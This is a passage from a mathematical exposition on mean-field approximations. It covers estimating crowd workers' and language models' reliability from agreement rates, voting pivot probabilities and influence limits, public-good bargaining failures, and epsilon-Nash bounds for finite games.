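The algebra is easier with a different measure of accuracy. Let a worker's reliability be x = 2p − 1, which is 0 if she guesses and 1 if she is always right. Let her net agreement be m = 2p_m − 1, the share of comparisons in which she matches minus the share in which she doesn't. The matching equation then simplifies to her net agreement being equal to her own reliability times the average reliability of her peers.

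Write x̄ for the group's average reliability and V for the variance of reliability within the group (dividing by n). Worker i's peers have an average reliability of x̄ − (xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1), so her net agreement is

mᵢ = xᵢ[x̄ − (xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1)].

Averaging this over the group gives x̄² − V/(n − 1). Under Assumption 9 the requester takes that average to be the square of the group's reliability, so her estimate of x̄ is

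√(x̄² − V/(n − 1)).

The estimate is too low whenever workers differ, even if she measures every matching rate perfectly. She then divides each worker's net agreement by this estimate to get that worker's reliability.

In a group of five, suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 65% of the time. Their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, so x̄ is 0.4 and V is 0.04. The best worker's peers have an average reliability of 0.3, so her net agreement is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and she matches a peer 62% of the time. The estimated group reliability is √(0.16 − 0.01), or 0.387. Dividing 0.24 by 0.387 gives her an estimated reliability of 0.62 and an estimated accuracy of about 0.81, which is nine percentage points too low. The estimated accuracy of the other four is about 0.66, which is slightly too high.

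The table repeats the calculation for a group of 100 in the same proportions, and for crowds that are ten percentage points less accurate.

| Group | True accuracy | Exact matching rate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 workers | 0.90 | 0.620 | 0.810 |
| 4 of 5 workers | 0.65 | 0.564 | 0.665 |
| 20 of 100 workers | 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.896 |
| 80 of 100 workers | 0.65 | 0.560 | 0.651 |
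| 1 of 5 workers | 0.80 | 0.530 | 0.673 |
| 4 of 5 workers | 0.55 | 0.511 | 0.565 |
| 20 of 100 workers | 0.80 | 0.559 | 0.795 |
| 80 of 100 workers | 0.55 | 0.510 | 0.551 |

The best workers come out too low because they are not their own peers. A worker who is better than her group gets compared only with the rest of it, which is worse than the group as a whole. She therefore matches less often than the approximation predicts for someone of her accuracy, and the requester puts the shortfall down to her own mistakes. For weak workers the effect runs the other way. To first order, the proportional error in a worker's estimated reliability is

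−(xᵢ − x̄)/[(n − 1)x̄] + V/[2(n − 1)x̄²].

The second term is the same for everyone and comes from underestimating the group average. It causes a worker of exactly average accuracy to be rated slightly too high, and workers are underrated only above a reliability of about x̄ + V/(2x̄). In the examples with 90% and 65% workers, that threshold corresponds to an accuracy of about 72.5%.

Both terms have x̄ in the denominator, so the errors grow as the crowd approaches chance. Lowering everyone's accuracy by ten points raises the best worker's error in the group of five from 9 points to nearly 13. Lowering it by another five points leaves one worker at 75% and four who guess. Every pair then matches half the time, the estimated group reliability is zero, and the formula for individual accuracy divides by zero. No other method could do better, since the labels of a single informed worker among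 guessers look just like guesses. To avoid dividing by zero, Liu and Chen assume that the requester knows a floor for accuracy above one half, and they raise any lower estimate of the average to that floor.

For some purposes the error does no harm. The approximation never puts two workers in the wrong order, provided the requester has exact matching rates and the rest of the group has positive total reliability. The difference between the net agreements of workers i and k is

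mᵢ − mₖ = (xᵢ − xₖ)(S − xᵢ − xₖ)/(n − 1),

where S is the sum of everyone's reliabilities. The second bracket is the total reliability of the other workers, so when it is positive, the more accurate worker always has the higher matching rate.

The estimates can also be good enough for combining labels. If the accuracies are known, the best way to label a photograph is a weighted vote in which a worker with accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). With the true accuracies in the group of five, the best worker prevails unless all four others oppose her, and the labels are right 90.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a simple majority. The biased estimates cut her weight by a third, from 2.20 to 1.45, but she and any one other worker still outvote the remaining three, and every decision stays the same.

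The error affects the requester's choice of bonus more, because that choice depends on the group average, and the estimate of that average is biased downward by an amount that depends on V. Suppose one bonus makes all five workers right 70% of the time, while a second makes one worker right 90% of the time and the other four 65%. Both true averages are 0.70, but the estimates are 0.700 and 0.694. A bonus that motivates some workers much more than others will therefore look slightly worse than it is.

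### Bias and sampling noise

The requester measures matching rates from a limited number of photographs, and the noise is often larger than the bias. Suppose she compares a worker's label with that of one random peer on each photograph. In the group of five, the standard error of the best worker's estimated accuracy is about 1.25 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, ignoring the smaller error in the group average. It falls to the size of the nine-point bias after about 190 comparisons. In the group of 100, the bias is only 0.35 points, and the noise remains larger until about 112,000 comparisons. If she compares each label with those of all 99 peers, she needs only about 8,000 photographs to reach that point, but that is still a lot for one person to label.

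The bias is inversely proportional to the group size, however many photographs there are, while the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for the bias to exceed the noise therefore grows roughly with the square of the group size. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) describe the crowds on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk as large, anonymous and transient. For a requester who sees each worker label a few dozen photographs, noise is a far larger source of error than bias. The bias matters for small, stable groups that label many photographs. Because Liu and Chen split the crowd in two, the relevant group is only half the size of the pool.

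The bias matters more for the long-run guarantee. For workers with differing accuracies, Liu and Chen prove a regret bound that again grows like T^(3/4), but the proof treats the mean-field equation as exact and accounts only for sampling error. With a fixed number of workers, sampling error disappears over the rounds but the bias remains. If the bias leads the requester to settle on the wrong bonus, she loses the same amount in every later round, and her total loss grows in proportion to T. The effect could take a very long time to show. After 10,000 rounds, the proof guarantees only that each measured matching rate is within about 0.1 of the truth, a margin far larger than the bias in a group of 100.

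### Solving the equations exactly

The approximation turns out to be unnecessary here, because the full system reduces to a search for a single number. The peers of worker i have a total reliability of S − xᵢ, so (n − 1)mᵢ = xᵢ(S − xᵢ), or

xᵢ² − Sxᵢ + (n − 1)mᵢ = 0.

If the requester knew S, this would be an ordinary quadratic equation for each worker. It has two roots that add up to S. If no worker's reliability exceeds the sum of the others', then xᵢ is at most S/2 and the smaller root is the right one:

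xᵢ = ½[S − √(S² − 4(n − 1)mᵢ)].

These reliabilities have to add up to S, which gives one equation in one unknown:

(n − 2)S = Σ√(S² − 4(n − 1)mᵢ).

This equation has at most one solution when n is at least 3 and every mᵢ is positive. Dividing both sides by S turns the left side into the constant n − 2 and each term on the right into √(1 − 4(n − 1)mᵢ/S²). Each of these terms rises with S, so their sum can equal n − 2 for at most one value of S.

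In the group of five, the net agreements are 0.24 for the best worker and 0.1275 for each of the others. At S = 2.2 the left side is 6.6 and the right side is 7.7, so S must be smaller. At S = 1.96 they are 5.9 and 5.4, so S must be larger. Both sides equal 6 at S = 2, and the formula then gives the exact reliabilities, 0.8 for the best worker and 0.3 for the others.

Bonald and Combes (2016) had published this solution in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* several months before Liu and Chen's paper. They write the unknown as x̄² instead of S and find it by repeatedly halving an interval. They prove that there is at most one solution without requiring the net agreements to be positive, and the computing time is close to proportional to the number of workers. Neither of Liu and Chen's reasons for avoiding the system therefore ruled it out. Bonald and Combes assume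 that S is greater than 2 to guarantee that the solution is the true one. Since nobody's reliability exceeds 1, this ensures that no worker's reliability is more than half the total. The group of five has an S of exactly 2, so it fails their condition but meets the weaker one above.

Noisy data may leave the equation with no solution. In the group of five, if the best worker's measured matching rate were above about 0.646 instead of 0.620, and the others' rates were correct, no value of S would satisfy the equation. With 200 comparisons, her rate has a standard error of 0.034, so this would happen quite often. In that case, Bonald and Combes set everyone's accuracy to one half, which amounts to a simple majority vote. Liu and Chen's approximation is cruder, but it still gives an estimate in this case.

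Bonald and Combes tested their algorithm on six public datasets with known answers. On the largest, with 2,665 tasks, a simple majority vote was wrong 14% of the time and their weighted vote 6%. On the smallest, with 108 tasks, weighting hardly helped, reducing the error rate from 24% to 23%. They bound the sampling error after t tasks by a multiple of √(log n/t), and this multiple grows as the true accuracies approach the point where the solution no longer exists.

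A requester who keeps a separate agreement rate for each pair of workers doesn't need the group average either. If Cᵢⱼ is the net agreement between workers i and j, then Cᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ, and for any three workers

xₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ/Cᵢⱼ.

In the group of five, the best worker has a net agreement of 0.24 with each of the others, who have a net agreement of 0.09 with each other. Her squared reliability is therefore 0.24 × 0.24/0.09 = 0.64, which again gives a reliability of 0.8. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) build an estimator on this identity, choosing for each worker the pair of peers whose labels agree or disagree most consistently. The estimator needs at least three workers who do better or worse than guessing. They also prove a lower bound on the number of tasks that any estimator needs, and their estimator matches it up to a constant and a logarithmic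 term. If the most useful pairs of peers have half the reliability, the number of tasks needed rises about sixteenfold. Any estimator therefore needs many more tasks when workers are close to guessing, and the mean-field estimate is also biased.

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) computes confidence intervals for workers' error rates from agreement within triples of workers, including when some workers have not attempted every task. When only some pairs of workers share tasks, whether the accuracies can be recovered depends on which pairs do. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) uses graph theory to analyse this dependence.

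### Dawid and Skene's method

The standard approach to this problem is much older than crowdsourcing. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the patient's true response is not available. Their model gives every observer a table, now called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each answer the observer might give for each possible true answer. The version with one accuracy per worker, as in the photograph example, is called the one-coin model.

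In expectation-maximisation (EM), the requester starts with a guess about the right labels, such as the majority vote. She estimates each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with those labels, then uses the accuracies to recompute the probability that each label is right, giving more weight to more accurate workers. She repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

With unlimited photographs, scoring the group of five against the majority vote gives the best worker an estimated accuracy of 0.83 and the others 0.72. The others look better than they are partly because each worker's own label counts towards the majority. Two more rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", bring the estimates to 0.84 and 0.67, and later rounds move them slowly towards 0.90 and 0.65.

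Dawid and Skene's method doesn't need Assumption 9, because it never replaces a worker's peers with a group average. It uses all the labels on each photograph, while the method based on agreement rates uses only how often each worker agrees with her peers. The extra information seems to have helped on Bonald and Combes's smallest dataset, where Dawid and Skene's method was wrong 10% of the time and the method based on agreement rates was wrong 23% of the time. On the other five datasets, the two methods' error rates were within two percentage points of each other.

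EM can stop at a local optimum, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes, so the starting point matters. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes a good starting point from the workers' agreement statistics. For the one-coin model, it needs only pairwise statistics and much milder conditions on the number of tasks than it does for the full model.

### Recent work on language models

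Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to groups of language models that answer or grade the same questions. The groups are small, often with fewer than ten models, so treating the average as independent of any one model would be risky. The recent methods estimate each model's reliability separately.

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used EM to fit the one-coin model to nine small language models. On 1,560 questions, a simple majority vote was right 63.0% of the time and the best single model 75.0%. Using eight sampled answers per model instead of one, with all models weighted equally, gave 71.4%. Weights that EM estimated without any correct answers raised this to 76.9%. Weights based on known correct answers gave 76.2%, which was not significantly different once the researchers allowed for variation in the fitting. This suggests that, on this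 benchmark, agreement among the models was about as good a guide to their reliability as an answer key.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others, then used the estimates in a weighted vote that they proved is optimal if the models err independently. Rozza and colleagues tested two versions of this method on 1,440 of their questions, with one answer per model. The versions scored 71.3% and 71.6%, compared with 72.4% for EM, but neither difference was statistically significant.

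When models grade answers on a scale instead of choosing between options, confusion matrices take more data to estimate. On a five-point scale each one has 20 free entries, and a typical evaluation set has only a few hundred items. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) replaces the matrix with five numbers per grader: one for how sharply the grader's ratings rise with quality and four for the cutoffs between adjacent ratings. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold. The paper also shows that estimating reliability reduces accuracy by an amount proportional to 1/N with N items, so below a certain N the plain average of the ratings does better. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) applies EM to comparisons between pairs of items, estimating the items' scores and the workers' reliability together.

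Most of these methods, including Liu and Chen's, assume that workers' mistakes are independent given the right answer. If some photographs fool many people, workers agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose that everyone in a group is right 70% of the time, and that the correlation between any two workers being right on the same photograph is 0.05. The average net agreement rises from 0.160 to 0.202, and the requester estimates an accuracy of 72.5%. The error remains if the requester solves the equations exactly or adds more workers. In a group of 100, this error of 2.5 points is about seven times the mean-field bias for the best workers in the earlier example.

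Language models often make the same mistakes. Rozza and colleagues found that their nine models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence predicts. Their fitted model had an average confidence of 99% in answers that were right 77% of the time. But extending it to allow for shared mistakes slightly lowered accuracy. *CARE* (2026) shows mathematically that the weights given to graders are biased if the method ignores hidden factors that several graders share, and it models those factors explicitly. In a large group, a requester would therefore do better to look for shared mistakes than to correct for the mean-field approximation.

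## One agent's chance of changing a decision based on the average

Payoffs that vary smoothly with an average, like the value of the beach, barely change when one agent in a large group acts differently. *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (2013) studies games in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and on a summary of everyone's actions. If one player can move the summary by at most τ, and payoffs change with the summary at a rate of at most ρ, then one player can change another's payoff by at most τρ. For an average of n actions between 0 and 1, τ is 1/n, so this limit is ρ/n.

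Decisions with a threshold don't fit this description, because no finite ρ covers the jump in the outcome. A voter who flips the decision changes it as much in a large group as in a small one, but in a large group she gets the chance less often.

The share of yes votes among n independent voters typically varies by about 1/√n, and one vote can change the decision only if the share lands within about 1/n of the threshold. If the expected share is at the threshold, the chance of landing that close is roughly 1/n divided by 1/√n, which is 1/√n. With 10,000 voters, each vote moves the average by 1/10,000 but has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome.

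### The probability of a tie

Suppose that n is odd and the majority wins. A voter is pivotal when the other n − 1 split evenly. If each of them tosses a fair coin, all 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns of votes are equally likely. Write k for (n − 1)/2, and C(2k, k) for the number of ways to choose which k of the 2k others say yes. The probability of a tie among them is then

C(2k, k)/2²ᵏ ≈ √(2/(πn)),

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. The probability is 0.080 for 101 voters and 0.008 for 10,001, so a hundred times as many voters makes each one about a tenth as likely to be pivotal.

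These figures depend heavily on the coin being fair. If each of the others says yes with probability p, each tied pattern of k yes votes and k no votes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ, so the fair-coin figure is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))ᵏ. When p is 0.6, this factor is 0.96ᵏ. For 101 voters, k is 50 and the factor is 0.13, which lowers the pivot probability to about 0.01. For 1,001 voters, k is 500 and the factor is about 1.4 billionths, which lowers the pivot probability to about 3 in 100 billion. In larger groups, much smaller departures from one half matter. With 10,001 voters, the probability falls from 0.008 to 0.001 if p is 0.51, and to about 3 in a million if p is 0.52.

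Real voters rarely know p that precisely. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The pivot probability is then exactly 1/n. To see why, imagine that each of the n − 1 others draws a random number between 0 and 1 and votes yes if it is below p. Since p is also a random number between 0 and 1, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n numbers. The number of yes votes is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1, and an even split is one of these n possibilities.

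*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) explains that the two calculations correspond to two standard measures of voting power. The Banzhaf index is a voter's probability of being pivotal when everyone else tosses a fair coin. The Shapley–Shubik index averages the probability of being pivotal over all values of p. For 10,001 voters under simple majority, the Banzhaf index is 80 times as large as the Shapley–Shubik index, entirely because of the different assumptions about the other voters.

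An analyst with polling data can do better than either. If p has a smooth probability density, with value f near one half, the pivot probability in a large group is about f/n. If polls make all values of p between 0.45 and 0.55 equally likely, the density is 10, and a voter among 10,001 has about one chance in a thousand of being pivotal. If the polls put p between 0.55 and 0.65, her chance is practically zero. Uncertainty about a p that all voters share acts as a common shock, so the pivot probability falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n even when a tie is plausible.

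### A limit on how many agents can have influence

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, define a player's influence as the largest difference her action can make to the expected value of a collective outcome. They prove an upper limit on average influence and another on the number of players whose influence exceeds a fixed level α. The second limit doesn't depend on n. Both limits hold for every rule that turns players' signals into an outcome, and majority rules attain them, so no other rule does better at giving many agents influence. The main assumption is that the players' signals are independent, at least conditional on some outside information.

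The proof is short when every signal is a fair coin toss. Let bᵢ be +1 if agent i says yes and −1 if she says no, and let g be +1 if the group's decision is yes and −1 if it is no. Agent i's influence on the probability of a yes is then E[g·bᵢ]. (If a yes from her makes a group yes less likely, swap her labels.) Adding this up over any k agents gives

total influence = E[g·S], where S = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ.

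Since |g| is at most 1, the total can't exceed E|S|. It equals E|S| when the majority of those k agents decides, because g then always has the same sign as S. The average influence of any k agents is therefore at most what they would have in a majority vote among themselves.

At most 63 agents can each have an influence above 0.1, however large the population is. In a majority vote among 63 agents, each has an influence of 0.101, but for 64 agents the highest possible average influence is 0.099. More generally, at most about 2/(πα²) agents can each have an influence above α, which is roughly 6,400 agents for α = 0.01.

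Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky found it surprising that majority rule produces the maximum number of influential players. A dictator has an influence of 1 and everyone else has none, so the total is 1. In a majority vote among 1,001 people who each vote by tossing a fair coin, each person has an influence of 0.025, but the total is 25.

When signals aren't fair coin tosses, the limit also depends on how often an agent sends an influential one. Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, consider outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1. They count the players whose signal has a probability above p of shifting the expected outcome by more than α, and prove that there are fewer than

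8/(pα²)

of them. They credit the case of fully independent signals to Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, and use an example of theirs to show that the limit has the right form. Suppose that each of 10,000 club members attends a meeting with probability 1% and that those who attend toss fair coins. About 100 turn up, and a yes from any of them shifts the expected outcome by about 0.08. If all 10,000 attended, the shift would be about 0.008. Every member thus has a small chance of sending a powerful signal. With p = 0.01 and α = 0.08, the formula allows up to 125,000 such players, so its constant is generous.

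These limits also require some randomness in each agent's behaviour. Without it, everyone on the winning side of a 501 to 500 vote is pivotal, and the number of such voters has no upper limit as the electorate grows. Suppose a machine counts the 1,001 ballots and misreads each one independently with probability 5%. A yes-voter's ballot matters only if the misreadings among the other 1,000 cancel out, which happens about 6% of the time. Her own ballot may also be misread, so her influence is about 0.05. With 100,001 voters it would be about 0.005. Her influence is this small even if everyone knows everyone else's intentions. However, the noise must be large enough for the size of the group. If the machine misreads only one ballot in a thousand, a voter among 1,001 still has an influence of nearly one half.

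### Votes that are not independent

The limit holds even with considerable dependence between votes. Gradwohl and colleagues assume only pairwise independence, which means that no vote gives any information about any other single vote. For example, suppose two voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, and a third votes yes exactly when the first two agree. Any two of the three votes are independent, although two together determine the third.

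E|S| is at most √E[S²]. When the fair coin tosses are pairwise independent, the cross terms in S² average to zero, so E[S²] is k. If k agents each have an influence above α, then kα is less than √k, so k is less than 1/α². At most 99 agents can therefore have an influence above 0.1, compared with 63 under full independence. Becker (2012), in *A note on the number of α-pivotal players*, reached a similar limit by splitting up the variance of the outcome. A fair-coin voter with influence α contributes α²/4 to that variance. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ¼, so there can be at most 1/α² such voters.

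Without full independence, however, these limits apply to what Gradwohl and colleagues call a player's effect, rather than to her influence. Her effect is the difference between the probability that the group decides yes when she votes yes and the probability that it does when she votes no. This equals her influence when votes are independent, but otherwise it also includes whatever her vote reveals about the others. If 1,001 people always vote alike, each has an effect of 1 because any one vote reveals the result, even though no single voter can change it. All 1,001 effects exceed any α below 1, so the limit fails in this case, which pairwise independence rules out.

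A voter can also be pivotal every time and have no effect on the probability that a motion passes. Suppose that a motion passes if the number of yes votes is odd, and that all the other voters decide by tossing a fair coin. Changing any one vote always changes the result, but the motion has a one-half chance of passing whether the voter chooses yes or no. It is therefore safer to measure how much an agent changes the probability of an outcome than how often she is pivotal.

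Small effects can make the group's decision predictable even when votes are dependent. Häggström and colleagues proved this for weighted majority votes, in which the side with more than half the total weight wins. Suppose that each voter says yes with probability p, which is above one half, and has an effect of at most δ. The votes may otherwise depend on one another in any way. The probability of a group no is then at most

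δp(1 − p)/(p − ½).

The group says no only if the weighted share of yes votes is at most one half, which is at least p − ½ below its expected value. For such a shortfall to be likely, many votes would have to be strongly correlated with the result, which is impossible when every effect is small. If p is 0.6 and no effect exceeds 0.01, the group says no at most 2.4% of the time. An analyst can then treat the decision, like the average, as practically known.

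Häggström and colleagues also proved that this fails for every rule that treats yes and no symmetrically and never penalises an option for gaining votes, except weighted majority rules. For example, suppose nine voters are split into three districts of three, and the side that wins two districts wins overall. One district, chosen at random, votes yes unanimously, and exactly one randomly chosen voter in each of the others votes yes. Each voter says yes with probability 5/9, and five of the nine always do, but yes loses two districts to one. Every voter's effect is zero because the result never varies. An analyst who looked only at the average and the effects would therefore always predict that yes wins, and would be wrong.

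### Public goods and the right to refuse

An agent with little influence has little reason to act if acting costs her something and her stake is modest. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky illustrate this with a public good, where each person weighs the cost of contributing against her influence on whether the group gets it. Suppose that contributing costs $5, the good is worth $100 to each person, and each contribution looks like a fair coin toss to everyone else. A person gains from contributing only if her influence is above 0.05. By the argument above, at most 255 people can have that much influence, even in a city of a million.

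Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, asked whether a better-designed bargain could solve the problem. In their setting, every agent must agree to a project, and only she knows what it is worth to her. They proved that if these values are independent and some mild conditions hold, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient project tends to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which the bargain fails even though everyone knows the project is efficient.

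A made-up example shows how small influence leads to the failure. A flood barrier would cost a town $50 per resident. Each resident values it at $100 or $20 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average value is $60, so in a large town the barrier is almost always worth building. The town can use any system of questions and payments, as long as the payments cover the cost on average and no resident expects to lose by taking part.

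Let q be the probability that the town builds the barrier, and let d be the average amount by which a resident raises that probability if she reports the high value instead of the low one. A low-value resident's report leaves the probability at q − d/2 on average, so she will pay at most 20(q − d/2) dollars. A high-value resident could pretend to have the low value. This would lower her chance of getting the barrier by only d, which is worth $100d to her, so the town can charge her at most $100d more than a low-value resident. Average revenue per resident is therefore at most

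20(q − d/2) + 50d = 20q + 40d.

The expected cost per resident is 50q. For revenue to cover it, 30q has to be at most 40d, so q can't exceed 4d/3.

Because the values are independent and equally likely, d can't exceed the probability that one person's vote decides a majority vote. In a town of 101 people, d is at most 0.080, and the town can build the barrier at most 10.6% of the time, although the barrier is worth building more than 99% of the time. With 10,001 people, the town can build it at most 1.1% of the time.

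Small influence is one cause of this failure. Another is that residents can hold out for a low price, because they can refuse to take part and nobody else knows their values. If the town could tax everyone $50 without their consent, it could build the barrier, and in a large town that would almost always be the right decision.

*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that the failure also depends on independent values. In the paper, residents have to agree unanimously to a polluting plant, and a firm can compensate them but can't charge them. In the simplest version, the plant harms some residents and not others, and each resident's report also carries information about her neighbours. The firm earns the most from a scheme in which residents who report harm get paid only if everybody reports it.

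Suppose all 100 residents face the same unknown probability of harm, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A harmed resident believes there is about a 2% chance that all the others are harmed too, while an unharmed resident puts that chance at about 0.02%. If the plant always operates, the firm can compensate harmed residents on average by paying each of them 50.5 times her loss only if everyone reports harm. An unharmed resident would then expect to gain only 1% of that loss by lying. This gain shrinks as the group grows, and Pesendorfer proves that the efficient decision becomes achievable. But residents have to accept a lottery in which the plant usually harms some of them without compensation.

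### Stakes that grow with the group

A voter who cares about other people has a larger stake in a larger group, and this can offset her smaller chance of being pivotal. Suppose the better outcome of an election is worth $100 to each voter. One voter cares only about her own $100. Another also values each dollar someone else gains at 10 cents, so her stake is $1,100 among 101 voters and $100,100 among 10,001. A vote is worth the voter's stake multiplied by her probability of being pivotal, and it costs her $5 in time.

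| How the others vote | Voter's concern | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | Herself only | $7.96 | $0.80 |
| Fair coin tosses | Others too | $88 | $799 |
| p equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | Herself only | $0.99 | $0.01 |
| p equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | Others too | $10.89 | $10.01 |
| p known to be 0.6 | Herself only | $1.03 | Practically zero |
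| p known to be 0.6 | Others too | $11.37 | Practically zero |

When p is uniformly distributed, the stake grows almost in proportion to n while the pivot probability falls like 1/n, so the value of the unselfish voter's vote settles at about $10. She should therefore vote whatever the size of the electorate, although a selfish voter should stay at home. When p is known to be 0.6, the pivot probability falls so fast that no plausible concern for others makes voting worthwhile in a large electorate.

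The unselfish voter also has to know which outcome is better. If she is 60% confident, she has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, so her vote is worth a fifth of what it would be if she were certain. In the uniform case that is about $2, less than the cost of voting. Concern for others therefore gives a good reason to vote to well-informed voters in open races, but not to everyone.

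Häggström and colleagues suggest another possible reason why people vote. Individual effects tend to be large in real elections, and a voter's effect may have more to do with her satisfaction and her ability to identify with the result than her chance of being pivotal does. However, a large effect doesn't mean that her vote changes the result.

An employer can also make the decision matter more to each worker by offering a larger reward. Suppose that effort costs a worker $1 and raises her chance of success from 60% to 80%. If the employer sees only whether the group's total reaches the level expected when everyone works hard, she can pay every worker a bonus when it does. In a group of 100, one worker's effort raises the probability of the bonus by about 0.02, so the bonus has to be about $50 per person. In a group of 10,000, it has to be about $500. The employer pays the bonus roughly half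 the time, so the expected cost per worker is $25 in the smaller group and $250 in the larger one. If she could see each worker's own result, she could pay $5 for each success in a group of any size, at an average cost of $4 per worker.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, prove a general version of this for workers whose results contain some independent noise. Let w be the largest reward the employer can pay, N the number of workers, and C the channel capacity of what she observes, which is the most information it can carry about individual results. If w²C/N is small, no contract can make workers do much more than they would without rewards. A single yes-or-no signal about the whole group carries at most one bit, so w must grow at least in proportion to √N to motivate them, as it does in the example. If she observes each worker separately, C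 can grow with N and the rewards can stay the same size.

Group bonuses become far less practical if the expected reward per worker also has to stay below a fixed limit, because Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the largest reward then has to grow almost exponentially with the number of workers. To keep the expected cost down, the employer would have to pay the bonus only for exceptionally good totals. For one worker's effort to change the odds enough, those totals would have to be extremely rare and the bonus correspondingly large. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that large groups that cooperate usually seem to monitor and punish individuals instead. For example, Quebec's maple syrup federation, with more than 7,000 producers, checks each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules.

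## How far a mean-field equilibrium is from an equilibrium of the finite game

In a mean-field equilibrium, every agent best-responds to a population average, and their responses together produce that average. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, call the first condition optimality and the second consistency. The crowd workers who try hard whenever effort costs them less than 15 cents meet both conditions, and their average accuracy is 0.75.

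Such an average is a fixed point because the agents' best responses to it reproduce it. If the workers instead expected their peers to average 0.65, effort would be worth 9 cents, 30% of them would try hard, and the average would be 0.69. If they then expected 0.69, the average would be 0.714, and repeating this step brings the average ever closer to 0.75.

In games with many periods, the fixed point is a sequence of population distributions, one for each period. Guo and Laurière show that an equilibrium exists in games with finitely many periods, states and actions if rewards and the chances of moving between states vary continuously with the population distribution.

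A finite group that adopts the strategies of a mean-field equilibrium is usually not in an exact Nash equilibrium. The group average varies by chance, and each agent has some effect on it, so an agent may gain by switching strategies. Researchers usually defend the mean-field model by proving that this gain is small.

### The standard argument

Suppose n agents each choose an action between 0 and 1. An agent's payoff depends on her own action and on the group average, which includes her. Let s be a mean-field equilibrium strategy, possibly randomised, and let m be the average it generates. Now suppose everyone uses s and one agent considers switching.

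The agents are symmetric, with the same payoff function and the same strategy, so the group average has expected value m. If they randomise independently, the average stays close to m, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). If one agent switches, the average moves by at most a further 1/n.

Continuity turns this small error in the average into a small error in payoffs. Suppose that a change in the average changes any payoff by at most λ times as much (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition). The agent's expected payoff from s is then within λ/(2√n) of its mean-field value. The expected payoff from any other action exceeds its mean-field value by at most λ/(2√n) + λ/n. No action beats s in the mean-field game, so in the finite game she gains at most

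λ(1/√n + 1/n).

With λ = 1, this is 0.11 for 100 agents and about 0.01 for 10,000. Everyone using s is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of this size.

If payoffs are continuous but no such λ exists, the gain still tends to zero, but the argument doesn't give a rate. If payoffs jump, as in a majority vote, the last step fails. If a common shock moves everyone's actions together, the average doesn't settle near m, and the independence step fails unless m can vary with the shock.

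Versions of this argument for games over time differ in their assumptions about the agents. Guo and Laurière assume that an agent's movements between states don't depend on the population, and they consider only deviations based on the time and the agent's own state. Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic Approach to Finite State Mean Field Games*, study games in continuous time with finitely many states and let movements depend on the population. They still find that an agent gains at most a constant divided by √n by deviating.

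Theorems also differ in whose gain they limit. Cont and Hu note that their bound on the average gain is weaker than a bound for every player. An average gain of one cent across 1,000 firms could mean that one firm can gain $10. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, observe that nearly all existing results control the gain only on average or in probability. They prove bounds that hold for all players at once, whatever their starting characteristics. Under weaker assumptions, their bound covers only players whose starting characteristics lie in a region that expands as the group grows.

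### Small gains and large changes in behaviour

According to Djete and Touzi, Roy Radner introduced epsilon-equilibria partly to model markets with a few large firms. In a market, knowing that epsilon is small can tell us little about what agents do.

Suppose that n firms sell the same product at a price of a − b × (average quantity), and that each unit costs c to make. A firm that takes the price as given would expand without limit if the price were above c, and would shut down if it were below c. The price in a mean-field equilibrium must therefore equal c, which requires an average quantity of

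q₀ = (a − c)/b.

Suppose that each firm produces q₀. No firm makes a profit, and no firm believes that it could.

In the finite market, each firm knows that producing less raises the price a little. If the others produce Q in total, a firm that makes q units earns q(a − c − b(Q + q)/n). Setting the derivative to zero and assuming that all firms choose the same quantity gives an equilibrium output of q₀n/(n + 1) per firm. The price then exceeds cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Both output per firm and price approach their mean-field values as n grows.

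Now suppose that everyone else stays at q₀ and one firm produces q. Its profit is

bq(q₀ − q)/n,

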